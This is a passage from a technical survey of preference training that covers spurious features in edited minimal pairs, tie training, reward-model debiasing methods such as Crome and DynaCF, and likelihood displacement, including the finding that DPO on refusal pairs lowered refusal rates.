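The same equation solves the least-squares problem of finding the weights that bring every margin as close as possible to 2/β. In this approximation, the chosen completion should not only win but win by the same amount in every pair. A feature that always differs by the same amount is ideal for this because its weight adds equally to every margin.

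The following example is invented and doesn't come from the paper. Suppose the intended feature is correctness on some numerical scale. Half of the repairs fix a small slip, for a difference of 0.5, and half fix a serious error, for a difference of 1.5. The editor adds exactly one sentence each time, so the length difference is always 1. With the weights measured in units of 2/β, the equations are

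1.25 × (weight on correctness) + 1 × (weight on length) = 1

1 × (weight on correctness) + 1 × (weight on length) = 1

The 1.25 is the average of 0.5² and 1.5². Subtracting one equation from the other gives a weight of 0 on correctness and 1 on length, even though every label is right and correctness alone would predict all of them. The next table shows how the weights change with the data.

| Difference in correctness | Difference in length | Weight on correctness | Weight on length |
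|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 1.5, equally often | always 1 | 0 | 1 |
| always 1 | 0.5 or 1.5, equally often | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 or 1.5, equally often | 0.5 or 1.5, independently of correctness | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 or 1.5, equally often | 1 in three quarters of pairs and −1 in the rest, independently of correctness | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 or 1.5, equally often | 1 or −1 equally often, independently of correctness | 0.80 | 0 |

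The weights depend on which feature's difference is more uniform across pairs. If correctness always differs by 1 and only the size of the length difference varies, length gets no weight, even though the chosen completion is longer in every pair.

This is a problem for uniform edits. The size of the improvement usually varies from prompt to prompt, because some errors are worse than others, while the by-product of a mechanical edit, such as an added caveat or a deleted greeting, hardly varies. If both differences are always 1, the equations fix only the sum of the two weights, and gradient descent starting from the reference model sets each weight to 0.5.

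Varying how much length the repairs add helps only partly, because the chosen completion is still always longer. It helps much more to have some repairs shorten the answer. When a quarter of them do, the weight on length falls from 1 to 0.125. A builder can therefore ask the editor to condense some answers while repairing them, and can choose those answers without regard to how serious the error was.

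### Mean bias and correlation leakage

Moya and colleagues separate the spurious weight into two parts. One is mean bias, which arises when a spurious feature is higher on average in the chosen completions, even if it has no connection with the intended feature. Suppose half of the pairs differ only in correctness, by 1, and the other half differ only in length, also by 1. The product of the two differences is then zero in every pair, but each feature still gets a weight of 1.

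Correlation leakage arises when the spurious differences are correlated with the intended ones, and it can occur even if the spurious differences average zero. Suppose the editor shortens the text by half a sentence when fixing a small slip and lengthens it by half a sentence when fixing a serious error. Chosen and rejected completions are equally long on average, so an audit of average length would miss the problem. But the learned solution has a weight of 1 on correctness and −1 on length. The negative weight makes the margin the same in both kinds of pair, but it also makes the model prefer shorter text for no good reason. An audit should therefore compare lengths separately for small and large repairs.

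By the main theorem, if either condition holds, the spurious weight is generically nonzero, meaning that it is zero only when the two parts cancel exactly. They cancel when correctness always differs by 1. Real data are unlikely to meet this condition exactly, though they may come close.

### More pairs of the same kind

The equation contains only averages over the distribution the pairs are drawn from. More pairs give more precise estimates of these averages, so the trained weights move closer to the equation's solution, including its spurious part. Moya and colleagues accordingly bound the loss of performance in deployment by the sum of an estimation term and a shift term. The estimation term shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs, apart from a small effect of regularization, while the shift term doesn't depend on the number of pairs.

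The spurious weight does harm only when the data change. If the intended features behave as before, the average log-probability that the model gives to the right label changes by about β/2 times the spurious weight times the change in the average spurious difference. In the invented example, a model with all its weight on length ranks every pair correctly when the better text is one sentence longer, but ranks every pair wrongly when it is one sentence shorter.

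The experiments support this. Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network as a reward model on features scrambled by a fixed random network, so the intended and spurious parts were no longer separate inputs. On test pairs with the spurious correlation reversed, accuracy levelled off at about 25%, even as the training set grew to 128,000 pairs. Making ties a quarter of the training set raised accuracy to about 70%.

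### Where the linear model stops being a guide

The straight-line approximation to σ is off by less than 0.02 when β × m is between −1 and 1, but by up to 0.12 when it reaches 2. In the invented example, putting all the weight on length gives β × m = 2 in every pair, which is outside the range where the approximation is accurate. Ordinary DPO training also leaves that range if it continues until the labels have a probability of 0.9, which requires β × m = 2.2.

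With the exact loss, the example has no finite solution, because larger weights always fit perfectly predictable labels a little better. The first gradient step adds equal weight to correctness and length. If training went on indefinitely, standard results on logistic regression imply that the ratio of the correctness weight to the length weight would approach 1 to 2. The zero weight on correctness is therefore not a literal forecast. Neither is the zero weight on length when correctness always differs by 1, since the ratio would then approach 2 to 1. The warning about uniform edits still applies, because at 1 to 2 the model ranks every pair wrongly once the length cue is reversed.

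Moya and colleagues tested the formula in simulations that satisfied its assumptions about features. When the margins stayed small, the learned spurious weights approached the predicted values. When Bradley–Terry labels depended only on the intended features, which were correlated with the spurious ones, the margins grew past the limit and the spurious weights ended up larger than predicted. In another setting with large margins, rescaling to account for the flattening of σ made the predictions match the simulations again.

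In a language model, training can also change the features themselves, and nobody has a list of them. We can therefore use the theory to guess which datasets are risky, but we need experiments to measure the size of the effect.

### Adding ties

Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which keeps the DPO loss and adds ties whose two completions differ in spurious features such as length. The ties are labeled at random, so these differences average to zero and create no mean bias. Their squares don't average to zero, so the ties enlarge the entry for length in S, which increases the penalty for putting weight on length.

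Random labels push the model towards indifference between tied completions, because the DPO loss responds more strongly to a label that disagrees with the model's current preference. Suppose the model favours the longer of two tied completions with β × m = 2. A label that agrees strengthens this preference with weight σ(−2), or 0.12, while a label that disagrees weakens it with weight 0.88. The disagreeing label keeps the larger weight until the model is indifferent, when the two weights are equal.

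The next table applies this to the invented example in which the editor always adds one sentence. Ties, which are pairs of equally correct completions, replace part of the data. The last column shows the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly when the better text is one sentence shorter.

| Share of ties | Length difference in a tie | Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Correct with the cue reversed |
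|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0% |
| 25% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 100% |
| 10% | 2 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 50% |

The ties contain no information about correctness, but the weight on correctness rises because length no longer substitutes for it. If length had never varied with the label, the weight on correctness would have been 0.80, so replacing half the data with ties recovers most of that weight. Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations and call it decontamination. The table also shows that a few ties with a large contrast can have as much effect as many ties with a small one. With the exact loss and unlimited training, the ties would drive the weight on length to zero while the weight on correctness kept growing.

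For the general case, Moya and colleagues derive a bound on the share of the spurious weight that remains:

remaining share ≤ a × V / (a × V + (1 − a) × T)

Here a is the share of ordinary pairs, V is the average squared spurious difference in them, and T is the same average in the ties. If 30% of the pairs are ties and T is five times V, at most 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32%, remains. The bound assumes that spurious features vary equally and independently of each other, and that adding ties doesn't strengthen the pull of the ordinary pairs towards them.

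### Choosing between two hotels

Moya and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with an artificial task. Each prompt describes a traveller and two hotels, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to choose the better hotel. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determine which one is better. Seven other details, including the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, are irrelevant, but in the 5,000 training pairs they correlate with quality at 0.99.

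To make each tie, the researchers took two hotels of nearly equal quality, gave one the most favourable values for all seven irrelevant details and the other the least favourable, and chose the label at random. In the control ties, the irrelevant details still followed the small difference in quality, so the contrast was weak. Ties made up 30% of the enlarged training set in both cases. The table shows accuracy on tests with the correlation intact, removed and reversed.

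| Training data | Intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| ordinary pairs and weak-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| ordinary pairs and strong-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Ties with a strong contrast cut the gap between the intact and reversed tests from 28 points to 6 without lowering the score on the intact test. Weak-contrast ties add the same amount of data, so comparing the two separates the effect of contrast from the effect of more data. The weak-contrast ties produce nearly all of the gain when the correlation is removed and more than half of it when the correlation is reversed. Strong-contrast ties add another 10 points on the reversed test, which is the best evidence that the contrast itself matters.

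The improvement is incomplete, because a model that ignored the seven details should score about the same on all three tests. The tie-trained model also recognised the better hotel more often when it came second in the prompt (93% against 81% on the reversed test), so the order of the hotels, another irrelevant feature, still influenced its choices.

A small share of ties produced much of the effect. Across runs with different shares, accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64% without ties to about 76% with 10% ties, and to 86% with 50%.

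The experiment only partly resembles an edited dataset, because its irrelevant details are in the prompt and the model only has to name a hotel, whereas an editor's by-products are in the completions that the model learns to write. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their data are synthetic and that they built the ties by hand or with simple rules, knowing which features were spurious. They leave open how to construct ties automatically and how much the completions in a supposed tie can differ in quality before the tie stops helping. They suggest three ways to build ties: changing a known spurious feature directly, changing style or length while preserving the content when the builder only suspects certain features, and pairing completions across prompts when the builder suspects none.

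### Objections to tie training

In a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter said the method seemed somewhat like cheating, since it prevents the model from learning a spurious correlation by weakening that correlation in the data. The commenter asked how the method would help with a feature such as "looks good to a fallible judge", which correlates with being good in most training data.

One author agreed that tie training changes the dataset but considered this an especially easy change. Ordinary preference training teaches a model to put weight on looking good, even if every label reflects true quality. Tie training reduces that weight by using pairs that are equally good but don't look equally good. The author conceded that such pairs can be hard to find and that tie training doesn't help with this. Tie training addresses what a model learns from correct labels, not the problem of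 wrong labels.

The commenter then raised a harder case, where the labels come from quick judgements and nobody knows the true quality. A builder could still pay for careful judgements, collect pairs that those judgements rate as equal, and use them to reduce the weight on features that fool only the quick judge. The author agreed, but added that ties can't make the model better than the careful judge. The commenter wanted a real test before drawing conclusions. The hotel task can't provide one because its builders know the true quality of every hotel.

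The objection is weaker when one completion is an edit of the other. It is hard to certify that two independent answers are equally good, but someone who adds a harmless sentence to a correct answer knows how the two versions differ and can judge whether the addition matters.

The author argues for labelling near-equal pairs at random, even when a careful judge could decide which completion is slightly better, because spurious features sway a judge most easily in close calls. The winners may then again tend to be the longer completions. Deliberate counterexamples, in which the better completion is shorter, reduce the weight on length faster than ties do. In the invented example, reversing a quarter of the pairs worked better than replacing half of them with ties. But counterexamples work only for features the builder has identified, and they can overshoot. If three quarters of the chosen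 completions were shorter, the weight on length would become −0.125. Ties pull the weight no further than zero, and they act on any spurious feature that happens to differ between the tied completions.

### Selecting the ties that matter

*Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up from October 2026, addresses the downside of training on many ties. Moya and colleagues take the chosen completion from an ordinary pair, change its spurious features by a fixed rule while keeping the relevant content the same, and pair the result with the original. In the hotel task, the rule replaces the seven irrelevant details of the winning hotel with those of another hotel from the data. A second task pairs a safe answer with an unsafe one. The researchers insert different numbers of one emoji into the two answers, usually more into the safe one, and the rule deletes every emoji from the safe answer.

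A tie has no effect if the model already scores its two completions equally, so the researchers first train on the ordinary pairs alone and look for ties whose completions this model scores differently. The method that takes less compute ranks the ties by absolute margin, which requires only the probabilities of both completions under the trained and reference models. The other method estimates how much each tie would change the model's reliance on spurious features, taking into account how the other weights adjust, because that adjustment can make some ties increase the reliance. In simulations with known features, the estimate had the right sign for 99.8% of ties, including all those with a predicted increase.

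With the correlation reversed, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached 92.1% on the hotel task after training with 500 ties selected by margin, and 74.6% with 500 random ties. On the emoji task, it reached 68.4% and 59.3%. Selection by margin needed 300 ties on hotels and 500 on emojis to beat 750 random ones, and it did at least as well as the method that takes more compute. Part of the advantage probably comes from favouring ties with a large contrast, which the earlier hotel experiment built in by hand.

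Selecting ties by margin works only if the two answers in each tie are equally good. Fixed rules for hotel details and emojis leave the content intact, but a language model asked to change an answer's style will sometimes damage the content. The trained model may then assign the pair a large margin because one answer really is worse, and the selection would favour such pairs. A builder using model-written ties should read the ones with the largest margins before training on them.

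### Putting the edited pair under an unrelated question

Reward models can learn the same by-products. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method for training reward models that creates ties without further editing. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or degrade one of them, with instructions to leave the rest alone, and the better version becomes the chosen completion.

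To make the ties, Srivastava and colleagues put such an edited pair, or an ordinary pair, under an unrelated question. Both answers are then equally useless, so the pair is labeled a tie. The texts are unchanged, so they keep every by-product of the edit. If clearer answers are always longer because the editor needs more words, the same length difference also appears in the tied pairs, where it should not affect the preference.

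The researchers trained reward models on the UltraFeedback dataset and compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds pairs to the data. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for models based on Gemma-2-9B that score each answer separately.

| Training | Average | Hard chat questions | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
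| RRM | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Most of Crome's lead over RRM comes from safety, and on hard chat questions it trails by more than 3 points. A version of the reward model that compares two answers directly had a larger lead, averaging 87.8% against 82.5% for RRM. That version also beat RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of change in reWordBench, which tests whether the ranking stays the same after changes such as paraphrasing or irrelevant additions.

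Srivastava and colleagues also trained without the ties and with other kinds of ties. Adding any kind of tie worked better than training on edited pairs alone. Ties made with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, while those made by rewriting the worse answer until its content matched the better one worked best on reWordBench. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B did the editing, Crome still beat RRM by 2.6 points on RewardBench and 3.2 on reWordBench, so the gains don't depend entirely on a strong editor.

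Because the ties use unrelated questions, a reward model could learn to check first whether an answer addresses the question and to reward length only if it does. That rule fits both the ties and the edited pairs. Models can learn conditional preferences like this, such as preferring bullet points in mathematics but not in chat. The results on reWordBench suggest that the models didn't rely completely on the rule, but a tie under the original question would exclude it. The paper's theorem doesn't exclude it, because the theorem assumes that changing a quality such as clarity never changes a spurious feature such as length. That assumption removes the by-product from the problem, although the authors discuss this kind of side effect elsewhere as a reason for using the ties.

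### Using edits as probes

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use edited completions to measure how much a reward model depends on surface features, and reduce the influence of pairs where it depends on them. They change only the surface of the chosen completion, keeping the prompt and the rejected completion fixed. They make the edits with rules rather than a language model, removing headings and bullet points, cutting repetition and neutralising overconfident wording. Each edited version must keep at least 55% of the original tokens, or 85% in mathematics, and edits to mathematics and code must preserve every number.

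During training, the current reward model scores both versions. A pair's sensitivity is the average change in the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, plus a penalty if the edited version scores below the rejected one. The pair's weight in the loss is 1 minus its sensitivity, with a minimum of 0.1. For example, if removing the headings reduces the gap from 0.8 to 0.3, the pair's weight is 0.5.

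The table shows the results on RM-Bench, a test of reward models whose hard questions are those where surface cues are least reliable.

| Base model | Training | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | ordinary | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | ordinary | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

The gains are concentrated where a model that relies on surface cues should do worst, which supports the explanation. On another benchmark, RewardBench2, the larger model gained only 0.1 points overall. When Liu and colleagues computed the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's overall score fell to 66.4%, below its score with ordinary training, because the pairs that encourage a shortcut can't be identified from a model that hasn't yet learned it. Recomputing the weights throughout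 training reduced throughput by 10% to 12%.

Liu and colleagues also trained on the edited completions, which lowered the average over three benchmarks from 74.9% to 74.4% or 73.8%, depending on the weight given to the extra pairs. These pairs labelled the edited completion as better than the rejected one, but never taught the model to treat the edited and original versions as equal, so the result isn't evidence against ties.

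Reweighting shifts the balance towards pairs in which the spurious feature plays no role, but a set of minimal pairs may contain none. If the editor has added one sentence in every pair, shortening the chosen completion by a sentence changes every score gap by the same amount in the linear model. All pairs then get the same lower weight, and the solution does not change. The builder of such a dataset has to add new pairs, either ties or repairs that shorten the text.

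### When a model makes the balancing edits

Edits meant to balance a dataset can have by-products of their own. Srivastava and colleagues warn that paraphrasing may change content as well as style, and that improving one quality may also change spurious features. The length gap in the MEDA pairs described earlier is an example. Liu and colleagues concede that their rules can remove useful information.

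Small random errors in ties do little damage. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, ties that also differed slightly in the intended features still reduced the spurious weights, as long as the spurious differences were much larger. Systematic errors do more damage. Suppose that half of the invented dataset consists of ties and that the editor's longer version is always slightly less correct, by 0.5. Marking the two versions as equal implies that an extra sentence makes up for the lost correctness. The weight on length ends at 0.36 instead of 0.17, and the weight on correctness at 0.55 instead of 0.67. When the length cue is reversed, the model gets half of the pairs wrong instead of none.

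As with the double rewriting in RATE, a builder can reduce this risk by having the same editor write both sides of a tie, one short and one long. Using several editors also helps, for much the same reason as using several generators. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove a related result about people who label data. Under certain assumptions, a method can recover the features that matter from what all the labellers share, but only if no spurious feature influences all of them. By analogy, if every editor lengthens the answers they repair, adding more editors won't help, and some repairs have to shorten the answer.

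## When widening the margin lowers the chosen completion

Even a balanced dataset can cause likelihood displacement, where the chosen completion becomes less probable while the margin grows. Minimal pairs need particular care because two completions that share most of their tokens tend to have similar gradients.

### One training step

In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, first released in 2024 and revised in 2025, Yuan and colleagues work out what one small DPO step does to each completion. Let g be the gradient of the chosen completion's log-probability, and h the gradient of the rejected one's. A DPO step moves the weights along g − h. The effect of a small move on a log-probability is the inner product of the move with that log-probability's gradient, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. To a first approximation, then,

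change in chosen log-probability = C × (‖g‖² − g·h)

change in rejected log-probability = C × (g·h − ‖h‖²)

Here ‖g‖² is the inner product of g with itself, and C is a positive number, the step size times β × σ(−β × m). Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement, because the change in each completion's log-probability depends on the other's gradient. If C is 1, the squared norms are 4 for the chosen gradient and 9 for the rejected one, and their inner product is 5, then the chosen log-probability changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one by 5 − 9 = −4. The margin grows by 3, so the loss falls, even though the model has become less likely to write the chosen completion.

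| ‖g‖² (chosen) | ‖h‖² (rejected) | Inner product | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | −2 | +6 | −11 | +17 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The margin can't shrink in this approximation, because its change is C times the squared norm of g − h, the difference between the chosen and rejected gradients. The chosen log-probability falls only when the inner product of the two gradients exceeds the chosen gradient's squared norm, which requires the rejected gradient to be larger. Yuan and colleagues often observed a larger rejected gradient. One likely reason is that a token's gradient grows as the token becomes less probable, and training makes the rejected text less probable.

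Training on the same dataset of summaries, Yuan and colleagues saw the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected completions drift up in Mistral 7B and down in Llama-3 8B.

### Shared text before and after the difference

If each completion is a single token, the inner product can be negative. Suppose the model considers four tokens equally likely, including "Canberra" and "Sydney". Raising the log-probability of "Canberra" means raising its raw score and lowering the other three, in proportions 3/4, −1/4, −1/4 and −1/4. For "Sydney", the 3/4 applies to its own score and the −1/4 to each of the others. The inner product of the two lists is −1/4, and each has a squared norm of 3/4. A step that raises one token's log-probability therefore lowers the other's, so widening the margin raises the log-probability of the chosen token.

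Yuan and colleagues prove this for a model in which only the last layer learns. That layer turns the hidden state, the list of numbers that the network computes from the text so far, into raw scores, and the hidden state stays frozen. The result also applies to the final token of two completions that differ only in that token. It doesn't guarantee that the chosen completion as a whole becomes more probable, because the probability of the shared opening can still drift. Yuan and colleagues expect this drift to matter more the longer the opening is.

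Shared text after the difference is a bigger problem. For this text, the analysis adds both completions' updates at each position into one adjustment of the raw scores, as if the network processed the two contexts identically. It also assumes that the shared words are at least as likely after the chosen token as after the rejected one, which is plausible when the chosen token makes the rest of the sentence true.

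As an invented example, suppose the model gives the chosen token a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.3. The chosen token's log-probability then rises by 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, in units of C. Suppose also that the next word is the same in both completions, that its probability is 0.7 after the chosen token and 0.4 after the rejected one, and that only one other word is possible there. In the chosen completion, that word's log-probability falls by 0.18. The log-probabilities of five such words fall by a total of 0.9, which is more than the chosen token's rose.

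This result depends heavily on the assumption of full sharing. If the network could adjust the two contexts independently, the same word would gain 0.18 instead of losing it. The direction also depends on which context predicts the word better. If the probabilities were swapped, so that the word was more likely after the rejected token, it would gain 0.36. A real network falls somewhere between full sharing and none.

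To test the analysis, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of short posts. The chosen and rejected completions always differed in one word, "positive" or "negative", but the researchers varied how much shared text followed it.

| Form of the completion | Chosen log-probability during DPO |
|---|---|
| "Positive." | rose |
| "Positive sentiment." | fell |
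| "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." | fell further |

The order matches the prediction. In completions that also had a shared opening, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for identical words were closely aligned, sometimes almost perfectly. However, the chosen log-probability fell in two cases, and the measured gradients did not meet the condition for a fall in either. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the one-step approximation is too loose. The experiment therefore supports the advice to keep shared endings short more strongly than it supports using the formula to predict when the chosen log-probability will fall.

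### How preferring "No" to "Never" raised "Yes"

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and much of the later work on it starts from that paper. They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In Razin and colleagues' simplest experiment, the chosen and rejected completions are one token each, so text shared between them can't explain a fall in the chosen completion's probability. Each prompt gives a statement and asks whether the model would say it. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt for 100 steps. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two points in training, averaged over up to ten runs with different prompts.

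| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Opposing or hedging tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none notable |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

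When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went mostly to variants of the chosen word, such as a lowercase "yes" or one with a space before it, but when they had similar meanings, much of it went to the opposite answer. Razin and colleagues counted only runs in which the loss fell at every step, so unstable training doesn't explain the result. Displacement also occurred without the supervised stage, although training on the "No" and "Never" pair then raised the probability of "Yes" notably only in Gemma-2B.

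This happens because of the last layer, which holds one vector for each token. A token's raw score is the inner product of its vector with the hidden state. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training pushes the hidden state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". This raises the raw score of every token whose vector points in that direction.

In an invented example, each token has two coordinates, one for how affirmative it is and one for how plain. "No" is (−3, 1), "Never" is (−4, −1) and "Yes" is (3, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 2), which cancels most of their shared negativity and leaves a direction towards plain and slightly more affirmative words. Moving the hidden state by half of this difference has the following effect.

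| Token | Change in raw score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Never | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Yes | +2.5 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Training has widened the margin between "No" and "Never" by 2.5, as intended, but the model now answers "Yes". The example holds the token vectors fixed, whereas real training also moves them. That movement helps the chosen token, so whether its probability rises or falls depends on which effect is stronger. Razin and colleagues prove that, other things being equal, the chosen token's log-probability falls faster when the inner product between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors is larger. In the models they tested, the difference between these vectors had a larger component at right angles to the chosen token's vector than along it, so unrelated or opposite words can gain substantial probability.

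This theory makes different assumptions from those behind the single-token result of Yuan and colleagues, which it seems to contradict. Razin and colleagues confirm that if the hidden state is frozen, training on one such pair can never lower the chosen token's probability. Displacement appears once the hidden state can change. The experiments are harder to reconcile, since the probability of "Positive" rose when it was preferred to "Negative" in GPT-2, while the probability of "Yes" fell when it was preferred to "No" in all three larger models. One difference is that GPT-2 trained on many posts, and the right label varied between the two words, so pushing every hidden state in the same direction would not have lowered the loss.

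A pair that differs in a single token, including the kind that pivotal token search produces, is therefore not automatically safe, because the meaning of the two tokens matters. Contrasting "divide" with "add" is probably safer than contrasting two near-synonyms, though nobody has tested this on pivotal tokens.

### Measuring similarity with hidden states

For longer completions, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts how strongly a pair will displace its chosen completion. Take the hidden state from which the model predicts each token of the chosen completion, and add these vectors up to get A. Do the same for the rejected completion to get B. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

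CHES = A·B − ‖A‖²

The score has the same form as in gradient entanglement but with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the chosen completion's probability will fall. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training.

The CHES score simplifies an exact expression from the theory, in which each inner product between two hidden states has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the tokens at those positions and on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues found that about 69% of the coefficients were positive on average, and they set every coefficient to 1. CHES therefore measures how similar the contexts are but does not account for which tokens the model has to predict from them.

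The score is also sensitive to length. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different answers were positive, so lengthening the rejected answer tends to raise the score. If every hidden state were the same vector of length 1, a chosen answer of 100 tokens and a rejected answer of 120 would score 100 × 120 − 100² = 2,000. With the lengths swapped, the score would be −2,400. High-scoring pairs in real data did tend to have longer rejected answers. A length-normalised version replaces the sums A and B with averages, which makes both example scores zero.

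Razin and colleagues tested CHES on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset with answers from many models. From a sample of 5,000 pairs, they took groups of 512 at five levels of the score, trained a model on each group with DPO, and recorded the average change in the chosen log-probability. In every model, the log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The score also predicted these changes on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm.

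Sorting the same pairs by edit distance relative to length revealed no such pattern. The chosen log-probability rose in nearly all the groups and fell only slightly in the rest. Sorting by the inner product of the two final hidden states did not reveal the pattern either.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

In the most consequential experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse harmful requests more reliably. They took about 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behaviour, and kept 85% for training. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model classified the responses, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them.

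The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts, both completions in the pair were refusals. Training on these pairs with DPO had the opposite of the intended effect.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on unseen prompts were similar. The models complied with some requests that they had refused in both of their original responses. No competing goal can explain this, since the training data contained nothing about being helpful.

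The loss separated two refusals, much as it did with "No" and "Never", and some of their probability went to compliance. The length-normalised CHES score is consistent with this account, since it tended to be higher for same-type pairs (two refusals or two compliant answers) than for mixed pairs. Training on either kind of same-type pair alone also lowered the refusal rate.

Razin and colleagues repaired the dataset by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which rewards a high probability for the chosen response regardless of the rejected one, also prevented the drop, but the refusal rate improved less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results to keeping 5%, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

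Five percent of this training set is only about 18 pairs, so some of the protection could come from training less. Training on a random 5% would be the natural control. Less training could explain why the rate didn't fall, but not why it rose. The experiment also used an aggressive learning rate, the largest of those tested that still lowered the loss over one pass through the data. Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is always harmful, and they point out that DPO has worked well for general instruction following.

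Training on ties may carry the same risk. Two refusals to the same request are often equally good, and Razin and colleagues got similar results when they labelled same-type pairs at random, which made most of their dataset close to a set of ties. Random labels push a model towards indifference between two good answers, but both can still become improbable. A builder who adds ties should track the log-probabilities of both completions and check what the model writes instead.

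### Whether a small edit distance is to blame

Before CHES, researchers usually suspected that a small edit distance between the two completions caused displacement. Pal and colleagues (2024) had shown in controlled settings that training on pairs with few differing tokens can lower the chosen completion's probability, and Yuan and colleagues build on Pal and colleagues' assumptions in their analysis of shared text. Razin and colleagues accept the controlled result but conclude from UltraFeedback that edit distance doesn't predict displacement in more general data.

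UltraFeedback doesn't settle the matter for a dataset made only of minimal pairs, because its answers mostly come from different models writing independently. Some of its pairs are very close. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) quotes one in which both answers are "Female." But the group with the smallest edit distances contained about a tenth of the sample, and its 512 pairs probably didn't all consist of an answer and an edited copy of it. Edit distance can fail to rank ordinary pairs and still identify a danger when it is extremely small.

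Part of CHES's success on UltraFeedback may also come from length. The test used the version without length normalisation, which rises when the rejected answer is longer, and a longer answer adds more terms to the rejected gradient. The answers in a minimal pair are nearly equal in length, so length provides little information there. The refusal experiment is better evidence that the score measures more than length, because the normalised version picked out the harmful pairs in that experiment.

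CHES is also exactly zero when two completions differ only in their last token. The hidden state used to predict a token depends only on the text before it, so the last token doesn't affect the score, and A and B are identical. "No" against "Never" therefore gets the same score as "No" against "Yes", although the experiments with these words had very different consequences. Including an end token after the answer adds one hidden state that differs, but its contribution is small in a long completion. Length normalisation doesn't help, because identical sums have identical averages.

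Minimal pairs that differ early and then share a long stretch of text can have nonzero scores, because every hidden state after the difference comes from a different context. But the contexts are similar, so the normalised scores will probably cluster near zero, the score identical completions get. A cutoff taken from ordinary data might then discard the whole dataset or keep all of it. Ranking minimal pairs against each other is more reasonable, but no published work has tested this.

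Yuan and colleagues varied the amount of shared text while keeping the contrast between "positive" and "negative", whereas Razin and colleagues varied the contrast and used no shared text. Both factors lowered the chosen completion's probability, and edit distance measures neither. Changing "The answer is No." to "The answer is Never." gives the same edit distance as changing it to "The answer is Yes.", and moving a one-word difference from the end of an answer to the beginning doesn't change the distance either. For minimal pairs, the meaning of the contrast and the length of the shared ending are better to check than the number of edited tokens.

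### Displacement is not a shortcut

Displacement and shortcut learning are different failures, though both can occur even when the labels are correct and the loss is falling. A model that has learned a shortcut ranks completions by the wrong property, while a model affected by displacement may rank the two completions correctly but generate neither.

| | Shortcut | Likelihood displacement |
|---|---|---|
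| Example after training on the Canberra pair | prefers longer city names | ranks Canberra above Sydney but answers "Melbourne" |
| Chosen against rejected on the training pairs | correct | correct |
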